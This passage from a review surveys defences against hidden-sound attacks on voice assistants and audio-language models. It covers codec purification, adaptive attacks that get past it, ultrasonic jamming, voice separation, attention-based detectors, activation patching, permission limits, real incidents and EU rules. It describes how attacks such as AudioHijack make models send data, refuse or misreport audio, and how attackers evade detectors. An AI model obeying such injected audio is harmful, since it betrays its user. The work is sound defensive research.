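| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

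EnCodec stopped nearly everything, but the team had not built the noise to survive any of these treatments. They warn that an attacker could, and their own results support this. Noise kept working after being shifted in time only if the team had built it with random time shifts.

The AudioHijack attack, which disguises its changes as room echo, was harder to detect by distorting the sound. Chen and colleagues tested WaveGuard, a method designed for speech recognisers that distorts a clip and checks whether the model's output changes suspiciously. They tried coarser rounding, resampling, filtering and a simplified model of the voice. All four versions scored below 0.6, where the score is the chance that the detector rates a random attacked clip as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. They think the distortions don't remove the echo-like changes. They also had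 to replace WaveGuard's original measure, which compares two transcripts letter by letter, because an audio-language model can word the same answer in many ways.

Some older defences try to rebuild the clean sound. Li and colleagues describe one, AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into natural recordings). Others transcribe one segment on its own and compare the result with the same part of the full transcript, or run several recognisers and look for disagreement. Running several recognisers relies on attacks often failing to transfer between them, so an adaptive attacker would have to build one sound that fools them all.

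Dompteur, a defence from 2021, removed the parts of a recording that people can't hear, such as sounds masked by louder ones, and trained the recogniser on what remained. An adaptive attacker could still fool the recogniser, but only with a perturbation that listeners could clearly hear. This is useful against a hidden attack on someone who is listening, but does little for a deaf user or for a file that nobody plays. The AudioHijack echo is also already in the audible range.

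### Testing with an attacker who knows the defence

Suppose the defence is some treatment $C$ that the software applies before the model $f$. The non-adaptive attacker maximises the error of $f(x+\delta)$. The adaptive one solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ L\big(f(C(x+\delta)),\,y\big),$$

and so looks only for changes that still do harm after the treatment. A test without this attacker shows that $C$ destroys one particular perturbation. It doesn't show that no other perturbation of the same size would survive.

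Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026), in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, measured how much this matters for EnCodec and two similar neural codecs, DAC and Mimi. These codecs compress sound in stages. The first codebook supplies the entry nearest to the encoder's vector $r_1$, the second describes what the first left over, and so on:

$$q_k = Q_k(r_k), \qquad r_{k+1} = r_k - q_k .$$

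With few codebooks, the rebuilt sound loses much of the perturbation but also some of the speech, while using many preserves both. The team first ran a non-adaptive, untargeted attack with its amplitude capped at 0.1% of full scale. The word error rates were as follows.

| Treatment before recognition | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
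| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

With no attack and no defence, the rates were 5.3% and 3.9%, so the neural codecs undid most of the damage. MP3 and Opus helped Whisper but made wav2vec 2.0 perform worse than it did with no defence, because such heavy compression itself causes errors. A medium number of codebooks usually gave the best results.

The next attack was adaptive and calculated the gradient as if the codec left the audio unchanged, the same shortcut that Roh and colleagues used for Opus. The codecs looked even better against this attack. EnCodec held Whisper's word error rate to 7.1%, although the attacker now knew about the codec and could use five times the amplitude.

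That result is suspicious because an attacker who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as a non-adaptive one. Prescott and colleagues found that the adaptive attack's optimisation had barely progressed. The codec had blocked the attacker's calculation, but that doesn't necessarily make the recogniser safe.

Their third attack computed gradients through a weighted mixture of codebook entries, much as AudioHijack does. It generally caused more errors than the other two, particularly with a small or medium number of codebooks, and largely removed the advantage of using a medium number. The team did not tune this attack separately for each codec, so an attacker who did might cause even more errors.

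These experiments cover untargeted attacks on two small recognisers, and a targeted attack through a codec may be harder. Still, they make the zeros in the "Hey Qwen" table much less reassuring. An attacker could start from Roh and colleagues' method, which perturbs sound inside EnCodec's representation.

Non-adaptive tests are still somewhat useful to a defender. An attacker who posts one altered clip to target many services can't adapt it to all of them, and a black-box attacker may not know which treatment a product uses. Relying on that ignorance is risky when the attacker can upload variations and see which ones work.

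### Blocking ultrasound

The microphone converts an ultrasonic command into ordinary speech before it reaches the model, so cleaning the recording comes too late. A microphone amplifier that stays linear would prevent the conversion, but it would be less sensitive if it resembles the one in the iPhone 6 Plus. In their work on ultrasound sent through tables, Liu and colleagues propose a defence for existing phones in which the loudspeaker continuously plays a weak perturbation on an 18,000 Hz carrier, which most adults don't hear.

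The defence exploits the same squaring that makes the attack possible. When the attacker's carrier $f_c$ and the phone's carrier $f_x$ meet in the microphone, the squared term multiplies them:

$$2\cos(2\pi f_c t)\cos(2\pi f_x t) = \cos\big(2\pi(f_c-f_x)t\big)+\cos\big(2\pi(f_c+f_x)t\big).$$

With an attack at 21,000 Hz, the first part lies around 3,000 Hz, in the middle of the speech range, where it garbles the hidden command. Without an attack, there is no strong second carrier, and the perturbation stays a faint high-pitched background. The team trained the perturbation with random start times and carrier frequencies because an attack's timing and frequency are unknown in advance.

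The defence blocked over 98% of activation attempts by each of three ultrasonic attacks at 50 centimetres, and the assistants still responded to normal speech. Detectors that switch the microphone off also stop the owner from using the microphone, and may react only after the command has run.

An attacker might respond by changing the carrier frequency. By the formula, a 40,000 Hz carrier would put the interference near 22,000 Hz, well above speech. However, Liu's team reports that protection improved slightly at higher carrier frequencies, which this simple calculation doesn't explain. Another drawback is that children in the household can often hear 18,000 Hz.

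### Asking the user to repeat

Zhang and colleagues designed a defence, Distributional Requery Guard, against their own infrasound attack. It adds up the energy at each frequency over the whole recording and divides by the total, so overall volume doesn't matter. Offline, a clustering program sorts training recordings into two groups, and the group with more energy between 5 and 20 Hz counts as attacked. If a new recording is closer to that group, the device asks the user to repeat the request. The model then receives both recordings and an instruction to answer only from what is intelligible and consistent in them.

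Across the six models, mean accuracy under attack rose from 28.5% to 46.1% when the second recording was clean. It rose less when the interference continued, so an attacker's simplest countermeasure is to keep the interference playing. The method also works only for live requests, because a finished meeting can't be recorded again.

The model recovered only partly, even when the second recording was clean. On questions about speech, sounds and music, the probability of the correct answer was 0.81 without an attack, 0.17 under attack and 0.66 with the guard. The first recording probably still affected the model's answers, so discarding it whenever the second one passes the detector might work better.

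The detector was less reliable on unfamiliar voices. On recordings of acted emotions, its reported precision implies 23 false alarms per 100 clean clips with the best training data, and 69 when the team trained it on audiobooks alone. This is presumably because the detector analyses the whole spectrum, and the actors' voices differed from its training data.

Zhang's team found that their guard worked better than the simpler approach of removing the low frequencies. This is surprising, because speech contains almost nothing below 20 Hz, so a filter should restore it. The infrasound may have been strong enough to push the recording past its maximum value. This would create distortion in the speech range, where a filter can't separate it from the voice.

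### Separating the voices

Liu and colleagues, in the study of instructions played over a user's voice, try to find the second speaker. Their system, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), first uses a neural network to split the recording into a main voice and whatever else is present. If the second track is loud enough to matter, another network turns each track into a vector that describes the speaker, and the software calculates their cosine similarity. A low value suggests two different people. Finally, a speech recogniser checks whether the second track contains meaningful words or just laughter and noise. CADV blocks the request only if all three checks point to an attack:

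$$\text{block if } \ \mathbb{I}_{\text{loud enough}} \wedge \mathbb{I}_{\text{different speaker}} \wedge \mathbb{I}_{\text{meaningful speech}} .$$

The user doesn't have to register a voice in advance, which helps with shared devices. But this also means the system can't identify the owner's voice and has to treat the dominant voice as the owner's.

The paper's abstract reports a best-case detection accuracy of 96%. Across all ten attack methods and 11 models, the average attack success rate fell from 49% to 14%, with large differences between methods.

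| Attack method | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Noise texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Speed | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Pulse | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| DolphinAttack | 81.6% | 34.0% |

CADV's false alarm rate depends on the background noise. It blocked at most 1.5% of legitimate requests with noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a small meeting room. It is therefore unsuitable in its present form for meeting assistants, which are supposed to listen to several people.

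Liu's team acknowledges that CADV is less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's voice, and leaves testing this to later work. A prepared attacker could clone the voice, since the team that sent ultrasound through tables needed only about five seconds of the owner's speech to do so. CADV also relies on detecting a second voice, which an AudioHijack recording does not contain.

### Warnings and self-checks

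The easiest defence is a developer instruction telling the model to ignore background noise, but Sadasivan's targeted attack worked despite it. Against the noise that spoils transcripts, the instruction lowered average perplexity only from 14 to 12.

Chen and colleagues went further and gave Voxtral-Mini examples of normal and hijacked requests. AudioHijack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour, and by more only for refusals and phishing, even though the attacker had not prepared for the warning. In the study of overlapping voices, two defensive prompts reduced attacks on Qwen3-Omni-Flash somewhat, but less than CADV did.

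Warnings probably do little because an AudioHijack recording contains no deceptive argument for the model to detect, and because training the recording on many requests also makes it robust to other unfamiliar text. *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that defences built for text jailbreaks or older audio attacks are largely ineffective against jailbreaks designed for audio-language models.

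In a self-check, the model compares its finished answer with the user's request. In Chen's tests, this caught 28% of attacks and falsely flagged 4% of clean responses. It worked better when the answer was openly malicious, and almost never caught refusals to help or false claims that the audio was empty. A model might legitimately give either reply, so the answer itself doesn't reveal the attack. An attacker who knows about the check can choose a target reply that fits the request.

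Another check hides part of the audio from the model and measures how much the probabilities $p$ of its next words change:

$$D = \text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}) + \text{KL}(p_{\text{masked}}\,\|\,p).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. Detection relies on adversarial recordings being brittle, which should make them react differently from natural ones. It scored between 0.71 and 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5. With the threshold set so that misses and false alarms were equally common, both rates were between 21% and 36%.

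### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false-alarm rate of 4% may sound tolerable, but attacks, like gunshots, are probably rare. Suppose a service receives a million clips and one in 10,000 contains an attack. With the self-check's rates, the outcome would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked clips | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Clean clips | 39,996 | 959,904 | 999,900 |

Only 28 of the 40,024 alarms (0.07%) would be real, so a reviewer would check about 1,430 alarms for each attack found. The service would still miss 72 attacks. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 36,000 clean clips for half of the alarms to be real.

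No one knows how common such attacks are, so one in 10,000 is only an assumption. At that rate, even if the detector caught 100% of attacks instead of 28%, only 0.25% of its alarms would be real if its false-alarm rate stayed the same.

Checking less often reduces false alarms. Suppose that all 100 attacks aim to trigger a tool, and that only one clean clip in 100 leads to a tool call. Checking only before tool calls would then produce about 400 false alarms instead of 40,000, and 6.5% of alarms would be real. The service can also respond to an alarm by asking "Did you want to send this?", which takes the user a few seconds, instead of blocking the request, which could leave them without help.

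### Looking inside the model

AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention away from the user's request, and this leaves a trace. For every layer and attention head, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention that the answer gave to the request from the attention it gave to the audio:

$$D_{\text{attn}} = W_{\text{audio}} - W_{\text{request}} .$$

They reduced the resulting long list of numbers to a few and trained a simple classifier on them. The classifier caught 93% of attacked clips, and 98% of the clips it flagged had been attacked.

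They then let the attacker adapt by lowering the attack's minimum for the audio's share of attention from 1.5% to 1%. The detector missed 31% of these attacks, up from 7%, and the share of its alarms that were real fell to 90%. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

This is the best detection result against AudioHijack, and to its credit the team tried to break the detector, but the attacker varied only one setting. A stronger test would add the detector's output to the attack's loss and minimise both together. The 98% figure also comes from a test in which attacks were common. If half the clips were attacked, the false-alarm rate was about 1.9%. At that rate, with one attack in 10,000 clips, only about 0.5% of alarms would be real. Only someone who runs the model can use this method, because a company that rents it through an API can't normally read the attention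 weights.

Instead of raising an alarm, software can try to repair the model's internal calculation. Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, did this against spoken jailbreaks. They ranked the model's artificial neurons by how much a perturbation changed their output on average over the $L$ steps of a recording:

$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\big|A_i(x_n+\delta_n)-A_i(x_n)\big| .$$

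Activation patching replaces the most sensitive neurons' outputs on the attacked audio with their outputs on a clean copy. It blocked up to 99% of the jailbreaks. When 5% of the neurons in the language model were patched, the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same, at 6.80 out of 10 compared with 6.77 without a defence.

The safety and quality results come from different set-ups. The team measured safety using clean outputs from the original recording, which a real defender doesn't have, but measured quality using a copy cleaned by noise-reduction software, as a real system would. So nobody has measured both for a version that someone could deploy. The noise-reduction software alone blocked 99.2% of the jailbreaks, though it lowered answer quality to 6.28. Patching may therefore do more to preserve quality than to improve safety, and it triples the computation.

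Djanibekov and colleagues argue that their patching defence withstands an attacker who can compute gradients through the model. However, their attacker computed gradients through the undefended model, so the attack did not have to account for the patching. The scoring also counted meaningless answers as safe, which favours any defence that damages the output.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, the developer attacks each example and then teaches the model to answer correctly anyway:

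$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner step finds the worst perturbation for the current weights $\theta$, and the outer step adjusts the weights to resist it. This takes a lot of compute because every training step includes an attack. Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Speech-enabled LLMs Against Adversarial Jailbreak Threats*, needed only four hours of harmful spoken requests and 150 hours of harmless speech. Under strong white-box attacks, safety improved by 45% to 300% relative to ordinary safety training, depending on the model. Because these gains are relative, a model with a low starting point could still fail often. If it resisted 20% of attacks after ordinary safety training, it would resist 29% with the smaller gain and 80% with the larger one.

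Prescott and colleagues note that adversarial training typically helps only against the range of perturbations used in training, so an attacker can try a louder sound or a different kind of change. The right behaviour is also easier to define for a jailbreak, which the model should refuse, than for an injected instruction, because a request such as "Send the notes to Anna" is legitimate when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from someone else.

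Backdoors need a different defence because the fault is in the model's weights. If the trigger is a person's ordinary voice, the recording contains nothing to clean. Li and colleagues know of no defence designed specifically for backdoors in speech recognisers, and further training on clean recordings doesn't always remove them.

### Comparing the sound with the picture

A trimodal model could in principle notice that church bells don't belong in a kitchen. *MADBench* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a soundtrack's background sounds fit the scene. Models that take in sound and video performed close to chance when simply asked. To find out whether they used the picture at all, the benchmark compares the detection score with the correct video and with a shuffled one,

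$$\Delta_{\text{pair}} = \text{AUC}_{\text{correct}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shuffled}} .$$

A model that compares the audio with the video should do better when given the correct video, but the gains were negligible or inconsistent. Detectors that used existing audio-visual encoders did better, so a separate detector may be more promising than asking the model to check itself.

Sound and video can each interfere with how a model interprets the other. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) found that changing the prompt did not help models detect misleading input, but removing the sound made three models five to six percentage points better at detecting misleading visual input. Qwen3-Omni, by contrast, was 14.4 points better at detecting misleading audio without the video. A checker could therefore describe the picture and the sound in separate runs, then compare the descriptions, so that an altered soundtrack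 can't influence the description of the picture.

Training may also help. *AVID* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-Omni to find mismatches in a video, name their type and mark when they start and end. But these benchmarks test ordinary mismatches, so they don't show how a checker would perform against a sound computed to fool it. An attacker could also choose a false sound that fits the scene, such as a dog barking in a park, which comparison with the scene would not expose.

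### Limiting what the model may do

None of these methods reliably stops a determined attacker from getting a bad instruction into the model. The remaining protection is to limit the harm the model can do by following one.

Voxtral-Mini tended to ask before sending an e-mail, which helped to limit AudioHijack's calendar theft to 59% of trials. This is some evidence that confirmation helps, but the behaviour wasn't designed as a defence against the attack, and the attacker hadn't tried to suppress it. An attacker could try to make the model write that the user has already agreed. Ordinary software that the model can't skip should therefore ask for confirmation, and the user should answer by touch instead of by voice. The screen should show the real recipient and content from the tool call, because a hijacked model might describe them falsely. A screen reader could read the same details to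 a blind user.

People stop reading confirmations if they see too many. An agent doesn't need most of them if it has only the permissions its task requires, a principle called least privilege. Software that summarises recordings needs only to read one file and return text. If it has no access to e-mail, no sound can make it send a message, however well the attacker has adapted.

Liu and colleagues propose trusting only the user's voice and no other sound around the device. The model can't enforce this rule reliably, but the software around it can. Once a conversation includes a downloaded clip or a recording of other people, the software could block payments and messages or require approval for them. The restriction should last for the rest of the conversation, because a planted instruction stays in the conversation's text after the clip ends. It should also cover anything the agent saves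 to memory, because the agent could read the instruction again weeks later.

Restricting a model's tools doesn't protect a person who relies on its answers. An attack can suppress a smoke-alarm alert without triggering a tool call or a permission request. A smoke detector wired directly to a flashing light or a vibrating pad protects a deaf resident better, because it reacts to smoke and has no microphone for an attacker to exploit.

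## What has happened outside the laboratory, and who must respond?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a malicious attack that used hidden sound to control a voice assistant or mislead an audio-language model. In an overview for general readers, *Hey Siri, Are You Listening to the Music or Taking Orders?*, Kingsley (2026) also found no real case of a hidden command.

Companies have, however, used inaudible sound to track people for advertising. In 2016, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent warning letters to 12 app developers. Their apps appeared to contain code from the company SilverPush that could listen through a phone's microphone for inaudible codes in television audio. Kingsley recounts that a year later, researchers found similar signals in 4 of 35 shops in two European cities and identified 234 Android apps that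 listened for them. These signals carry data to apps built to receive them, so they don't mislead a model. But shoppers couldn't hear them, so finding them took a deliberate search.

### Accidents, and one advertisement

Voices from loudspeakers have often set off devices by accident. In 2014, an Xbox advertisement with spoken commands switched on consoles across the United States and started a game, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures.

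In the best-known case, a San Diego news programme in January 2017 covered a six-year-old who had ordered a dollhouse through her family's Amazon Echo. The presenter repeated the request on air, and viewers complained that their own Echos had responded. Fortune (2017) described a shopping spree with erroneous purchases. But according to another story in the AI Incident Database, the presenter knew of only a handful of complaints and didn't think any order had gone through.

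In Britain, an Amazon advertisement prompted a viewer's Echo Dot to try to order cat food. The viewer tried to get the advertisement banned, but the advertising regulator cleared it. Amazon has since given its devices "acoustic fingerprints" of its advertisements so that the devices ignore the wake word in those recordings. This works only for recordings that Amazon has in advance, and an attacker would not supply one.

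In a more recent accident, at a Meta conference in September 2025, the venue's loudspeakers broadcast a chef saying "Hey Meta, start Live AI". Meta's chief technology officer said that this started the assistant on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses in the building and overloaded the server for the demonstration. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* (2025) reports that he did not explain why the assistant then kept repeating the same wrong statement to the chef. Meta AI had no way to restrict sensitive commands to the owner's voice, an option that Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri all offered.

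Burger King, by contrast, set off other people's devices on purpose. In April 2017, it broadcast a 15-second advertisement in which someone in a Burger King uniform asked, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers read out the first line of Wikipedia's article on the burger, which someone had rewritten a week earlier to resemble advertising copy. Anyone could edit the article, so Burger King did not control the answer. Journalists changed the text, and a speaker read out their version minutes later. The same day, Google stopped its devices from responding to the advertisement.

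Viewers could hear the command in the Burger King advertisement, so they complained quickly and Google knew what to block. A hidden command broadcast the same way would not alert viewers or Google.

### Flaws without known victims

Researchers have also found product weaknesses that no attacker is known to have exploited. A team at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that an Amazon Echo would obey commands played through its own loudspeaker, which could let an attacker make purchases or control appliances. Amazon fixed the flaw, according to the OECD's *Amazon Alexa Vulnerability Enables Self-Issued Malicious Commands* (2022).

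Another flaw let near-ultrasonic commands reach two generations of the Echo Dot. Its public record, GCVE's *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), rates the severity at 7.6 out of 10. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation, which in its scheme means that there is no evidence of attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. But the same record links to two research projects and a video that it labels as exploits, so at least the claim about public demonstrations looks wrong. The scoring system has no option for sound, so the record places the attacker on an "adjacent network".

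Entries in incident databases also need checking. The OECD's monitor classifies AudioHijack, the attack hidden in altered recordings, as an "AI Incident" that directly caused harm, but its machine-written explanation describes only a research demonstration and identifies no victim. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 34*, which covers the dollhouse broadcast, is dated January 2018, a year too late. None of the entries described here involved an attacker using hidden sound on the public, so counting such entries as attacks would overstate how many have occurred.

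### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

Suppose that $N$ attacks have taken place and that each has a probability $r$ of becoming publicly known, independently of the others. The probability that none has become known is

$$(1-r)^N .$$

If half of all attacks were reported, the chance of seeing no reports after five attacks would be only 3%. If one in 100 were reported, that chance would be 37% after a hundred attacks and 5% after about 300. The lack of reports therefore makes a large number of conspicuous attacks unlikely, but it is weak evidence against a small number of attacks that are hard to notice.

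The value of $r$ is much higher for a fraudulent bank transfer than for a false meeting summary or a missing alarm. Even when someone notices a failure, they may misjudge the cause. When Meta's demonstration failed in front of an audience, Mark Zuckerberg blamed the Wi-Fi, and the loudspeaker explanation came only after engineers investigated.

Accidental activations also make attacks harder to notice. Researchers have found more than 1,000 words and phrases that wake voice assistants by mistake, according to the OECD's *Voice Assistants' False Triggers Lead to Widespread Privacy Violations* (2020), so an owner whose speaker suddenly lights up could assume it was a false trigger. If the company keeps only a transcript, a hidden command looks like any other request.

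Prompt injection through text, by contrast, is well documented outside the laboratory. The security company Barracuda found phishing e-mails written to manipulate both the recipients and their AI assistants (Mascellino, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, 2026). Another company, Zscaler, found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, 2026). Microsoft observed many attempts to plant product recommendations in assistants' memories through links that fill in a prompt when clicked.

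Attacks through sound may be harder to find than these cases, because defenders can search e-mails and web pages for suspicious instructions, whereas an AudioHijack recording contains no words to search for. Attackers may also have little reason to use sound while text works and takes less effort. Both explanations are plausible, and the second would mean that attacks through sound are rare for now. That could change as text filters improve and more agents process audio.

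### What researchers disclosed, and how companies replied

Chen and colleagues write that they told the affected providers about AudioHijack. CyberInsider reports that the providers were Microsoft and Mistral and that the team contacted both before publication.

In a statement to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Futurism, Microsoft thanked the researchers and said that the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself". It added that, in practice, developers often build models into applications, and that it offers them tools and guidance for adding protection. Mistral did not answer the magazine's request for comment, though it may have replied to the researchers privately. Neither company is reported to have changed its model in response.

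Microsoft described the study accurately, since Chen's team did not test a finished product. But the company did not say that any specific protection stops the attack, and the warnings and self-checks the team tried stopped few attacks.

Phone makers' responses are harder to trace. Liu and colleagues attacked Apple, Samsung, Huawei and Google phones with ultrasound sent through tables, but their paper does not mention contacting the manufacturers. Another group, which hijacked a Doubao phone, informed the Doubao and Qwen teams but reported no fix.

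Companies have acted quickly when they could fix a problem simply, such as by blocking one advertisement. There is no simple fix for the way microphones turn ultrasound into speech, and phones sold in 2024 still had this weakness, which researchers demonstrated in 2017.

### Who should carry the defence?

Microsoft's statement puts much of the practical burden on application builders. They decide which tools a model can use and when a user must approve an action, so they are best placed to prevent an unauthorised payment or e-mail.

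Chen and colleagues conclude that reliable detection requires examining the model's internal behaviour, which suggests that whoever runs the model should do it. Their best detector used attention weights, which Microsoft can read in its hosted model but its customers normally can't. A host therefore needs to do more than tell its customers to add protection. A company that downloads a model's weights and runs it on its own computers has to do these internal checks itself.

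Others blame the device. After the Burger King advertisement, Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Roberts (2017, *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*) that always-on speakers had a basic design flaw because people other than the owner could activate them. UploadVR similarly argues that voice authentication would have prevented the mass activation at Meta's conference. It probably would have, although a cloned voice might pass the check. Device makers also have to deal with ultrasound, because their microphones turn it into speech.

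The most sensible division of responsibility is for the device maker to protect the microphone, the model's host to check for manipulation inside the model, and the application builder to limit what the model may do, since those are the parts they control. But each can assume that another has dealt with the problem, so someone has to test the finished product with sound played in a room. The company that sells the product is the obvious candidate.

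### What the rules require

US law offered little help against the Burger King advertisement. Roberts concluded that nothing appeared to stop other companies from doing the same. Rotenberg's group had earlier asked the FTC to investigate whether always-on devices broke wiretapping or unfair business practice laws, but the agency declined. In the SilverPush case, FTC staff had warned developers that they might break the law if their apps listened without telling users. That warning covered secret listening, but Burger King had played a sound that triggered other people's devices. An attacker who used sound to steal money or data would still be subject to fraud and computer crime laws.

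The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. They must be as resilient as possible to errors that arise in their surroundings, and must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against inputs designed to make a model err. The article doesn't mention sound, but ordinary background noise counts as an error from the surroundings, and a perturbation played near a microphone counts as an input designed to make a model err. The article sets no measurable threshold, such as a maximum attack success rate at a given distance.

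Article 15 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that sorts emergency calls or recognises emotions in a voice, but usually not phone assistants, smart speakers or meeting summarisers, so the requirement would not cover most products in this field. Article 15 also doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

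When the requirement applies, the provider of the high-risk system will be mainly responsible. The provider is usually the company that puts the finished system on the market under its own name. If a separate company supplies the model, it must give the provider the information and technical access needed to comply. The Act settles part of the dispute over responsibility, but only for high-risk systems.

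The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, last updated in 2025. In its terms, a sound that makes a detector miss breaking glass is an evasion attack, and a recording that carries instructions from a third party is an indirect prompt injection. Both categories can include ambient sound. The taxonomy gives developers a common vocabulary and describes known defences and their limits, but it isn't binding.

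OWASP, a non-profit that publishes voluntary security advice, warns in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications that an injected prompt can work even if people cannot see or read it, as long as the model processes it. In principle, this includes hidden sound, although OWASP's example of a multimodal attack uses an image. OWASP advises developers to limit the model's permissions, require human approval for risky actions, and keep outside content separate from the user's instructions. That separation is difficult with live sound, because the two are already mixed when they reach the microphone.

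For smart speakers, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act may matter more than the AI Act. It covers connected products whether or not their AI is high-risk, and puts smart-home voice assistants in a class that needs stricter checks before sale. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to tell the authorities, from September 2026, when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products, and to meet its security requirements from December 2027. This reporting could reveal some audio attacks, if the manufacturer can distinguish a hidden command from the owner's request.
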